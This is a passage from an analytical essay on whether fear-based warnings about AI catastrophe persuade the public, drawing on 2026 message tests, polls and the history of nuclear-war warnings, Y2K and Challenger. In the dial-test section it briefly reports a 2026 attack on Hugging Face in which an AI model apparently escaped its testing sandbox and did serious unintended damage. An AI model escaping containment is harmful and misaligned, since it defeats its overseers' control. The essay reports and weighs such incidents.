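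Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, but they should have done about as badly if thoughts of death put people off. The focus groups also brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers whose families link their suicides to chatbots, as examples of the worst that AI can do, and messages about children were among the most effective. A defender of the theory could reply that someone else's death doesn't remind people of their own, but that reply is harder to make about nuclear or biological weapons. The older research on fear appeals also found that mentioning death made no consistent difference.

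The point about exponential growth is plausible but untested. Researchers could test whether people who estimate exponential growth well find extinction messages more compelling than other people do.

Personal relevance best fits the success of messages about jobs. But people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom must have retired, were among the most responsive to those messages, and childless people ranked messages about children second. These respondents may have been thinking about relatives or friends, but if concern for other people counts as personal relevance, it is hard to say what result would contradict the explanation.

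A simpler possibility is that people chose the dangers they thought most likely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely. Someone who expects AI to take their daughter's job and thinks extinction far-fetched would choose the jobs message even if they had no psychological defence against thinking about death. Critics of extinction talk would call that choice sensible. People who think extinction is likely would answer that the public underestimates the risk, and that a campaign about jobs doesn't correct this.

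Trippenbach and his co-authors are among those worried about AI risk. They come from the campaign agency Blue State, a European think tank and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. They write partly for colleagues who were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that this anger might produce only age limits for chatbots. Soares would expect this, since he thinks laws against nearer harms wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

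### "Regardless of how common they may be"

Trippenbach and colleagues base their advice to campaigners on the availability heuristic. They write that Raine's death comes to mind so easily that people think such outcomes are more common than they may be. They recommend using stories like this to raise AI's importance as a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be".

So a message can succeed by their standard while leaving its audience with a false belief about how often something happens. Critics say extinction warnings exaggerate a danger, and here people who fear extinction recommend a technique that exaggerates how common an immediate harm is. The harm is real, and even a very rare death might justify better safeguards. But a parent who relies on one detailed story to decide how worried to be is likely to misjudge the risk.

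A campaign could tell the same story and add that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and that nobody knows how often this happens, but that might make the message less effective. Trippenbach and his co-authors didn't ask respondents how common they thought any of the harms were, so their test can't show how much less accurate the winning messages made those estimates.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches as evidence for such stories. Searches for "AI extinction" reached a small peak after the one-sentence statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. The contrast is suggestive, but they warn that search figures are volatile and don't predict lasting action. People may also have been looking up a lawsuit they had just read about.

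### Dial tests in the summer of 2026

MaxDiff compares whole messages, while a dial test records how people react to each part of a message as they listen. Listeners turn a dial up when they like or believe what they hear and down when they don't, and researchers can plot the group's average from moment to moment. Afterwards, the researchers usually ask the listeners to explain the peaks and dips.

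Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The sessions were on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

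Then more details of the Hugging Face attack came out. For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives and explained the attack instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

The table shows how people reacted to particular claims.

| Claim | Reaction |
|---|---|
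| AI is making people dumber | Weak, because users didn't think it applied to them, though they did worry about children |
| AI is dehumanizing | Much better, especially among liberals |
| AI companies need "more regulation" | Conservatives distrusted the general idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules |
| AI will transform health, food production and the economy | Many participants didn't believe it |
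| AI will be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children | Participants rejected it |

Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and then describing the Hugging Face attack as an emerging problem. The speaker should mention future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people without anyone directing it, only after these, and end with specific laws. By this account, a message can mention extinction and still be effective if the audience has first heard about something that actually happened. This partly contradicts the advice to leave extinction out, and it supports listeners who ask exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

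The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence because the script changed in other ways. The August version also replaced the claim about people becoming dumber and added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests or how many people took part, and it reports no results for moderates.

The study also doesn't report what participants believed about the attack afterwards. Most of them learned about it from a script meant to persuade them. The published outline describes the attack as a case of a model "escaping its 'sandbox'", the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing it, and leaves out circumstances that Newport thought important, such as the hacking tools that people had given the agents. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can do serious unintended damage, but much weaker evidence that an AI would try to kill everyone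 or could succeed. In the second round, participants started mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so some of them may have relied on fiction when they inferred from an attack on one company that AI could end the world.

The first round also suggested that campaigners may not need to frighten people about catastrophe to win agreement. Whether or not they were worried about future disasters, participants supported all six proposed policies, which included government safety tests, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. But agreeing in a focus group takes little effort. Fear of catastrophe might still affect how much people would do to get a law passed, which Engagious didn't measure.

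### Did AI become a bigger issue in 2026?

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The foundation's publicity was more excited, with *On the Razor's Edge* quoting the founder, Sander Volten, as saying that concern about AI was "about to break into the mainstream". The hacking incidents of the following summer, Coxon's resignation and the American midterm elections of November 2026 all tested that prediction.

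Recent polls show that Americans are worried. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers were worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October. Respondents to these questions did not have to weigh AI against anything else.

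Exit polls come closer to measuring salience, although they asked about data centres rather than AI as a whole. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes an NBC News poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. However, voters could name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living major factors, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

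A list of issues can hide worries about AI, though, because a voter who is afraid of losing her job to a chatbot may well pick "the economy". Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that voters treat AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

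Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting the construction of data centres, including a ban in Ohio. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans by the same researchers, 65% opposed having data centres built nearby. When people explained this in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

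Only that last group might include many people thinking of extinction, and the one respondent Talking Points Memo quotes from it called for better regulation and proof of safety. So water, noise and bills probably did more than fear of superintelligence to turn people against data centres. This supports the advice to campaign on concrete, nearby harms, although data centres weren't among the six themes in the MaxDiff test. The ballot measures also gave voters a simple action with an obvious effect, in line with the research on efficacy.

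None of these polls repeats the foundation's 2025 question, so they can't show how far AI has moved up the list. They also can't show that the incidents or warnings of summer and autumn caused the change, because opinion had already turned against data centres by March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans answered the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. A third round with the same questions could show whether attitudes changed after his warning, though it would still be hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of everything else that happened that autumn.

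## Did graphic depictions of nuclear war inform or mislead?

People who want the public to act on AI risk often point to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a podcast episode from March 2026, opens with the film. The hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, think the film helped President Ronald Reagan understand what nuclear war would do to people and nudged the superpowers towards disarmament. They have long wanted "a Day After for AI" and hoped the documentary *The AI Doc* would be it.

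Sceptics use the same history differently. James Lewis, whose CSIS essay traces the fear of AI back to nuclear war, calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

Both sides therefore accept that the nuclear danger was real. Much of what people said about it can also be checked, which isn't true of what people say about superintelligence.

### "I write this to frighten you"

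After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), they stressed that America couldn't keep its monopoly, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. But in an October 1945 poll cited in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023), only 17% of Americans wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of bombs, and 85% approved of the attacks on Japan.

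That month J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the work on the bomb, told President Truman, "I feel I have blood on my hands." Truman was disgusted and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". The scientists decided to appeal to the public instead.

Graphic depictions of nuclear war were meant to frighten people. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) quotes the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advising a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". The chemist Harold Urey began a 1946 magazine article, "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio programme described an attack after which troops closed off the city and nobody buried the dead. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* published "Mist of Death over New York", in which radioactivity and panic leave 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks. One of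 the magazine's editors asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article, which the editor wanted to be as sensational as possible within the limits of facts "which are true or which could be true".

Those limits are very different. Somebody made up the figure of 389,101, though it reads like a count. "Hundreds of thousands" would have been about as frightening without suggesting that anyone could calculate the toll to the last person.

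The scientists' main claims have held up better than such details. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* recounts that most experts gave the Soviet Union four or five years to build a bomb, while two senior officials, Leslie Groves and Vannevar Bush, gave it about twenty. The Soviets tested one in 1949, after four years, so the more alarming forecast was right. There is still no reliable defence against a large missile attack. The claim about civilisation is harder to judge. Civilisation survived the arms race, which counts somewhat against "probably", but it may have survived by luck.

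Some official reassurances about radiation were false. When the journalist Wilfred Burchett reported radiation sickness in Hiroshima in September 1945, the *New York Times* ran stories giving the government's position that such reports were Japanese propaganda. Boyer sees this as the start of decades in which officials played down radiation.

### Hersey's survivors

John Hersey's *Hiroshima* filled a whole issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946. It follows six survivors of the bombing and is more graphic than most of what the scientists wrote. In one scene a minister takes a woman's hands to pull her into a boat, and the skin comes off them like gloves. Hersey writes in restrained prose and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

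Boyer credits Hersey with making Americans see the deaths of individual men, women and children where they had seen only a ruined city. Americans had few other sources, because the occupation authorities were suppressing the most horrifying films and photographs. Of the first 339 readers who wrote to Hersey, 301 praised the work warmly. One hoped it would counteract the "4th of July attitude" that most people had toward the bomb. People who write to an author aren't a representative sample of readers, and we can't tell from their letters how many readers changed their minds.

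If Hersey's *Hiroshima* misleads anyone, it probably makes the bomb look too mild. Hersey put the dead at 100,000, but he could only interview survivors, so all six of his subjects lived. He could also rely on witnesses because the bombing had already happened, whereas anyone writing about AI extinction has to argue that it is likely enough to worry about.

### What the fear achieved

By 1950 the campaign for international control had failed. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb that January, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and had helped lead the campaign, wrote a year later that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated". They had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it. He thought the scientists had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind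 hatred".

Boyer largely agrees, and even argues that the arms race and the hysteria about the Soviet Union were rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. That seems to blame magazine articles for too much. Americans would have been alarmed anyway when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for control, imposed communist governments on eastern Europe and tested its own bomb. Boyer himself lists Soviet policy among the causes of the scientists' decline.

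The public may also have understood the warnings quite well. If the monopoly couldn't last and there was no defence, one obvious response was to have more bombs than the enemy. The scientists' facts supported their alarm much better than their remedy. *Nature* warned that doomsday talk about AI could have the same effect.

Melillo blames the failure partly on the lack of anything for listeners to do. From late summer 1946, radio programmes including Bob Hope's carried the scientists' messages. One told listeners that they were sitting on "a keg of dynamite" and should learn all they could about the atom. Another suggested reading the newspapers and forming discussion groups. The scientists never raised enough money for the pamphlet meant to explain more. Melillo's explanation fits the research on efficacy, though a better pamphlet wouldn't have persuaded Stalin.

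The campaign against nuclear tests went better. From 1954, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive strontium around the world, and it turned up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Campaigners asked governments to stop the tests. Boyer judges that public fear played a crucial part in the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. This time, people feared a harm that was already happening, and campaigners demanded something that three governments could do. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout but did not end the arms race.

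### A hundred million viewers

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* when the television network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, according to Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation*. In the film, missiles hit Kansas City, and people in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, sicken and die over the following weeks. The film never makes clear which side started the war. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) reports that the Defense Department would have helped with the production if the script had clearly blamed the Soviets, but the film-makers refused. The film also told viewers nothing about how likely such a war was.

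The network wanted the film to show less destruction than a real attack would cause. Common Dreams (2025) quotes one of the producers, Austin, as saying, "I thought we stopped short of telling the real truth." The film ended with a caption saying that the effects of a full attack would probably be worse, a kind of correction that few warnings include. At about the same time, a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, was assuring Americans that "with enough shovels we'll all make it". The film gave viewers a much better idea of a large nuclear war than Jones did.

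Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people's estimates of its probability had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. The drop in efficacy therefore didn't stop people from planning to act, contrary to what Witte's theory would suggest, although they may not have followed through on what they told interviewers.

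Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the enormous publicity around it. But Soviet negotiators also walked out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, and without an unaffected comparison group, the survey can't separate the effect of the walkout from the effect of the film.

People's views on what the government should do hardly changed after the film. Schofield and Pavelchak remark that polls about policy had given the impression that the film had little impact, and GBH reports the media scholar David Craig's view that opinion shifted only nominally because most of the public already favoured disarmament. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, finds that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling. The big demonstrations also came before the film.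 About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, so the film can't have "crystallized a mass movement against nuclear weapons", as Harris says it did.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". His own reaction was that America must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war.

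People who retell the story tend to leave out the deterrent. On the podcast, Raskin says Reagan wrote that the country must do "all we can to see that we never have nuclear war". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris says the film left Reagan depressed "for several weeks", but Reagan didn't write in the entry how long the feeling lasted. On 18 November Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over", by arguing that it showed why his policy had to continue.

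The film moved him, then, and he drew from it the conclusion that he already held. Whether it also helped to change his policy towards the Soviet Union depends on what else was happening:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1982 | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| March 1983 | He proposes a shield against missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
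| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which worries Soviet leaders |
| 18 November 1983 | The Pentagon briefs Reagan on its plan for nuclear war |
| 16 January 1984 | He makes a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes the Soviet leader |
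| December 1987 | The two men sign a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles |

The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that American policy reversed in the ten weeks between a senior diplomat's hard-line speech on 31 October and Reagan's speech in January (Hoover Institution, *Reagan's Plan*). According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she names the film and the shooting down of the airliner among the causes, but others doubt there was a reversal and think Reagan stayed a hard-liner who simply accepted Gorbachev's concessions. Enck (2021) puts more weight on what Reagan learned about the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, and describes a gradual shift with some wavering.

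Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, gives the film more credit than most, but even he lists it as one of several events that autumn and accepts that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The briefing Reagan received from his own generals on 18 November seems at least as likely to have influenced him. He called it "a most sobering experience", and wrote in the same diary entry that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them America had no such intention. The film may well have made him readier to think so, but nobody can say by how much, and the treaty also depended on Gorbachev.

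### Nuclear winter

ABC followed the film with a discussion, with guests including Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter. Three weeks earlier, on Halloween, he had told scientists and reporters in Washington about nuclear winter, a danger the film mostly left out. He opened by wishing that what he had to say were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

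The idea was that burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. If the soot rose above the clouds, rain couldn't wash it out, and it would block sunlight for months. The land underneath would freeze, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Sagan had worked on the calculations with Richard Turco, who coined the name "nuclear winter", and three NASA scientists. They estimated that in a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought that even 100 megatons, a small fraction of the world's arsenals, might cause freezing if it hit cities.

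Sagan described nuclear winter in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on 30 October, before the paper came out in *Science* on 23 December, though the team had shown the results to a large meeting of scientists that April. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts that Sagan soon afterwards used the results in *Foreign Affairs* to argue for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. That number depended heavily on the lowest and least certain part of the estimate, the point at which the cooling would begin.

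The model behind the estimate treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans. The paper warned that heat from the oceans would soften the cooling, but headlines usually leave out such caveats. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model that included more of these factors and found much milder cooling, which some people called nuclear autumn. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They thought the smoke could still do harm, since a few cold weeks in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

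George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. Russell Seitz declared the theory dead in the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) began by quoting Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* essay (1983), which said that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims do to be taken seriously.

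This only appears to contradict Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar". Price was asking when a danger is likely enough to justify a precaution, while Sagan was asking when people should believe a prediction. Someone can think a 5% chance of nuclear winter is ample reason to cut arsenals and still object when a scientist talks as though the chance were 90%.

Sagan and his colleagues were more careful about extinction than some of their critics imply. A companion paper in *Science* said that the extinction of humanity "cannot be excluded". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post by Seitz, says Sagan went "so far as to posit" it. Like Coxon's "could", the original wording describes a possibility without indicating how likely it is.

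### How much soot?

In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues returned to the question with far better climate models. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C, more than the difference between today and the last ice age. A war between India and Pakistan that put up five million tonnes would cool it by a little over 1 °C.

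Seitz compares such single-digit figures with the −25 °C of 1983 to show how far the claim has shrunk. The comparison is unfair and would also mislead readers, because the older figure is a temperature on land, while the newer ones are falls in the average for the whole globe, including the oceans. In Robock's simulation of the larger war, parts of Eurasia cooled by more than 30 °C. Modern results for the largest war still show the freezing continents described in 1983, though the claim about very small wars has weakened considerably.

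But these simulations start with the soot already in the air. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for instance, assumes the same five and 150 million tonnes and calculates the effects over 15 years. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether a war would put that much soot so high. A team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, argued in 2018 that most of the smoke from an Indian-Pakistani war would stay too low to affect the climate much. On the other side, Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite data on Canadian forest fires in 2017 showing that sunlight can heat smoke and lift it far into the stratosphere. It is unclear whether smoke from burning cities would behave the same way.

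Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to examine the question. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds major uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the food supply, and concludes that they prevent precise predictions for any given war. Such uncertainties build up quickly. Suppose a researcher estimates the soot by multiplying four quantities, such as the number of cities hit, the material that burns in each, the share that becomes soot and the share that rises high enough to affect the climate. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, an estimate of five million tonnes could mean anywhere from 0.3 million to 80 million. The extremes are unlikely, because all four errors would have to point the same way, but even the middle of that range covers very different outcomes.

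*Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post, reports that the committee gives no death toll, whereas other researchers have estimated between one and five billion deaths. The committee wants future studies to cover the "realm of possible outcomes" and not only extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists are still divided.

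Sagan was alarmist about the 100-megaton threshold in the strict sense that he claimed more certainty than his model could support. Still, nuclear war planners had spent more than thirty years estimating deaths from blast, heat and fallout while ignoring smoke, which may be the largest cause of death in a big nuclear war. Hardly anyone at the time called that omission misleading.

### Living memory

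*The Day After* could make nuclear war salient, but warnings about extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI. They argue in a footnote that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover, because two cities had been destroyed with nuclear weapons and many millions of people had lived through other bombing in the Second World War. In 1983 an audience could still connect the film to something they or their parents remembered.

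This is probably part of the answer, but it fits the history only loosely. Memories were freshest in 1946, when the scientists' campaign failed. Few Americans had been bombed, and by 1983 more than half of them had been born after the war. By Boyer's account, the memory of Hiroshima faded around 1950, returned with the campaign against testing, faded again in the later 1960s and returned in the early 1980s, so campaigners were reviving the memory as much as relying on it. People who shared the memory also disagreed about what it meant, and many veterans remembered Hiroshima as the reason they were alive.

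Earlier warnings about AI had no real attack to cite. The incidents of 2026, which happened after Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, supplied one, the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody died in that attack, it left no ruins to photograph, and most of the people in the August dial tests hadn't heard of it, so as a memory it is nothing like Hiroshima. The suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots are closer to Hiroshima in emotional force, but they are evidence about a different danger.

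The incidents also require more inference than Hiroshima did. In 1946, a person could imagine a nuclear war mostly by multiplying, since one bomb had destroyed one city and a hundred bombs could destroy a hundred. The physics was settled, and generals who wanted more bombs agreed with pacifists about what a bomb would do. Inferring extinction from the Hugging Face incident requires accepting that future systems will be far more capable, that their aims will conflict with ours, that nobody will correct this in time, and that the systems will be able to act on those aims in the physical world. Informed people dispute each of these steps. The probability of nuclear war was as unknowable in 1983 as p(doom) is now, but the audience in 1983 knew what a nuclear war would be.

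Daniel Kwan, a producer of *The AI Doc*, found AI harder to depict when he tried to follow *The Day After*. He told Center for Humane Technology that nuclear war has "one basic worst case scenario that you could depict", whereas AI would need a million films. Nuclear winter shows that even the nuclear worst case was less obvious than he suggests. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than a nuclear strike, because a strike is sudden and total, while nuclear winter involves uncertain effects spreading through connected systems. The essay is referring to disinformation and polarisation, but the comparison also suits extinction warnings, since they too depend on a chain of steps that nobody can safely test from end to end. But Sagan's critics could build a better model and get a different temperature, whereas nobody has yet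 written down a model of AI catastrophe that both sides would accept as a way to settle the argument.

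## What do false alarms and ignored warnings show?

People cite other precedents besides nuclear war. Those who doubt the warnings about AI point to predicted catastrophes that never happened, while those who give the warnings point to disasters that someone foresaw. Some of these examples turn out to support the other side.

### The two lists

In his CSIS essay, Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He cites a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, the population bomb, peak oil, and a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, dates the first popular fear of technology destroying civilisation to right after the First World War and finds that new ones have followed ever since. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much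 greater than the supply", but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be considered separately.

Several of these entries are not clear false alarms. Lewis's figure of 7 million Covid-19 deaths counts only those that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some other estimates are above 20 million, so the pundit was roughly right. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and didn't exceed that level until the fracking boom almost half a century later, although forecasts of an early world peak were wrong. After the First World War, people feared that another war with worse weapons would destroy civilisation. The Second World War didn't do that, but it killed at least 60 million people.

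Lists of ignored warnings usually include the *Titanic*, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the first weeks of Covid-19. Price uses the first two to show what happens when people in charge ignore a warning.

### *The Population Bomb*

The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the sceptics' favourite example. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he describes a taxi ride through a Delhi slum on a "stinking hot night", with people eating, washing, sleeping, begging and defecating in the street. He writes that he had long understood the population explosion intellectually but came to understand it emotionally that night. The scene is vivid and probably accurate. But Delhi then had about three million inhabitants, far fewer than greater Paris, so Ehrlich was frightened by poverty rather than by the number of people.

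He also made forecasts that anyone could check:

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people starve | The 1970s | Famine deaths fell to one or two million a decade |
| The world's death rate rises substantially | None given | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| The United States rations water, then food | 1974 and 1980 | It did neither |
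| England ceases to exist (an even bet) | 2000 | It still exists |

The death rates come from Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), and the famine figures from Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) lists the forecasts about rationing and England. Famine counts miss some deaths from hunger, such as those of children who die of ordinary diseases because they are badly fed. The falling death rate is harder to dismiss. Ehrlich seems to have noticed the problem with the date quite early, because the revised edition of 1971 moves the deadline for the famines to the end of the 1980s.

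Some people defend failed warnings by saying that the warning prevented the disaster. Ehrlich can't use that defence, because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". New varieties of wheat and rice, which farmers were already planting, proved him wrong.

Ehrlich's critics aren't always careful either. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* says he warned that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980. That number seems to come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", his 1969 story about an imagined future, in which a fictional government report makes the claim. Ehrlich did mean the story as a warning, but a detail in a scenario isn't a forecast, and readers may treat the plot of *AI 2027* the same way. Critics also often recall that Ehrlich lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon. He had wagered that five metals would become more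 expensive between 1980 and 1990, and had to pay Simon $576.07. Economists later tried the same bet on other decades of the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost.

His exaggerated warning also did harm. The Los Angeles Times column, drawing on the journalist Charles Mann, describes population programmes that paid health workers by the number of contraceptive coils they inserted, and that sterilised millions of people in several countries, often by coercion. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, adds that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for forced sterilisations in India. Governments had their own reasons for these programmes, and other writers had raised the same fear, so his book was only partly to blame.

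### Y2K

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. People feared power cuts, bank failures and worse at midnight on 31 December 1999. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Businesses and governments spent perhaps $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

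The Y2K bug was real. A Michigan grocer sued his supplier in 1997 because his tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. After 2000 began, a faulty program in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. An American spy satellite system failed for a few days, though a faulty repair caused the failure.

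One way to judge whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster is to look at those who made few of them. Italy and South Korea spent little and had hardly more trouble than the United States. Around 1.5 million small American businesses had reportedly done nothing, yet on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration got about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

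This is good evidence that the worst forecasts were wrong and that much of the late spending was wasteful, though not that all of it was. Countries that started late depended less on computers, and they could install software that other people had already paid to fix. A small shop could wait until something broke, but a bank couldn't risk losing track of its loans. Both sides can cite the same event, because programmers correctly warned about a fault and then repaired it, while other people predicted a collapse that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

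### Challenger

*Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. As Price recounts, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had told his managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of human life. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against launching for hours. Their managers agreed at first. Then a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, and the managers overruled their engineers.

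The memo was stark but not graphic. Boisjoly named a part and said what would follow if it failed, without describing anyone's death.

NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

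Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which must have made the managers' figure look reasonable. But if the true risk was one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. The safe flights were nearly as likely under either estimate, so nobody could use them to tell which was right.

The case is less helpful for deciding which warnings to believe. Boisjoly's memo is famous because the shuttle exploded, and nobody has collected the memos of engineers who objected to launches that went well. The ice warnings sent to the *Titanic* are also remembered because disaster followed. The British inquiry into the sinking found that captains had for years kept up their speed near ice in clear weather without accidents.

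### "Risk is low"

Many early official messages about Covid-19 were calm. On 14 January 2020 the WHO repeated a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. "No evidence" can mean that researchers looked hard and found nothing, or that they had barely begun to look, and readers can't tell which. On 1 February the American surgeon general, Jerome Adams, posted a rhyme saying that the risk was low for coronavirus but high for flu.

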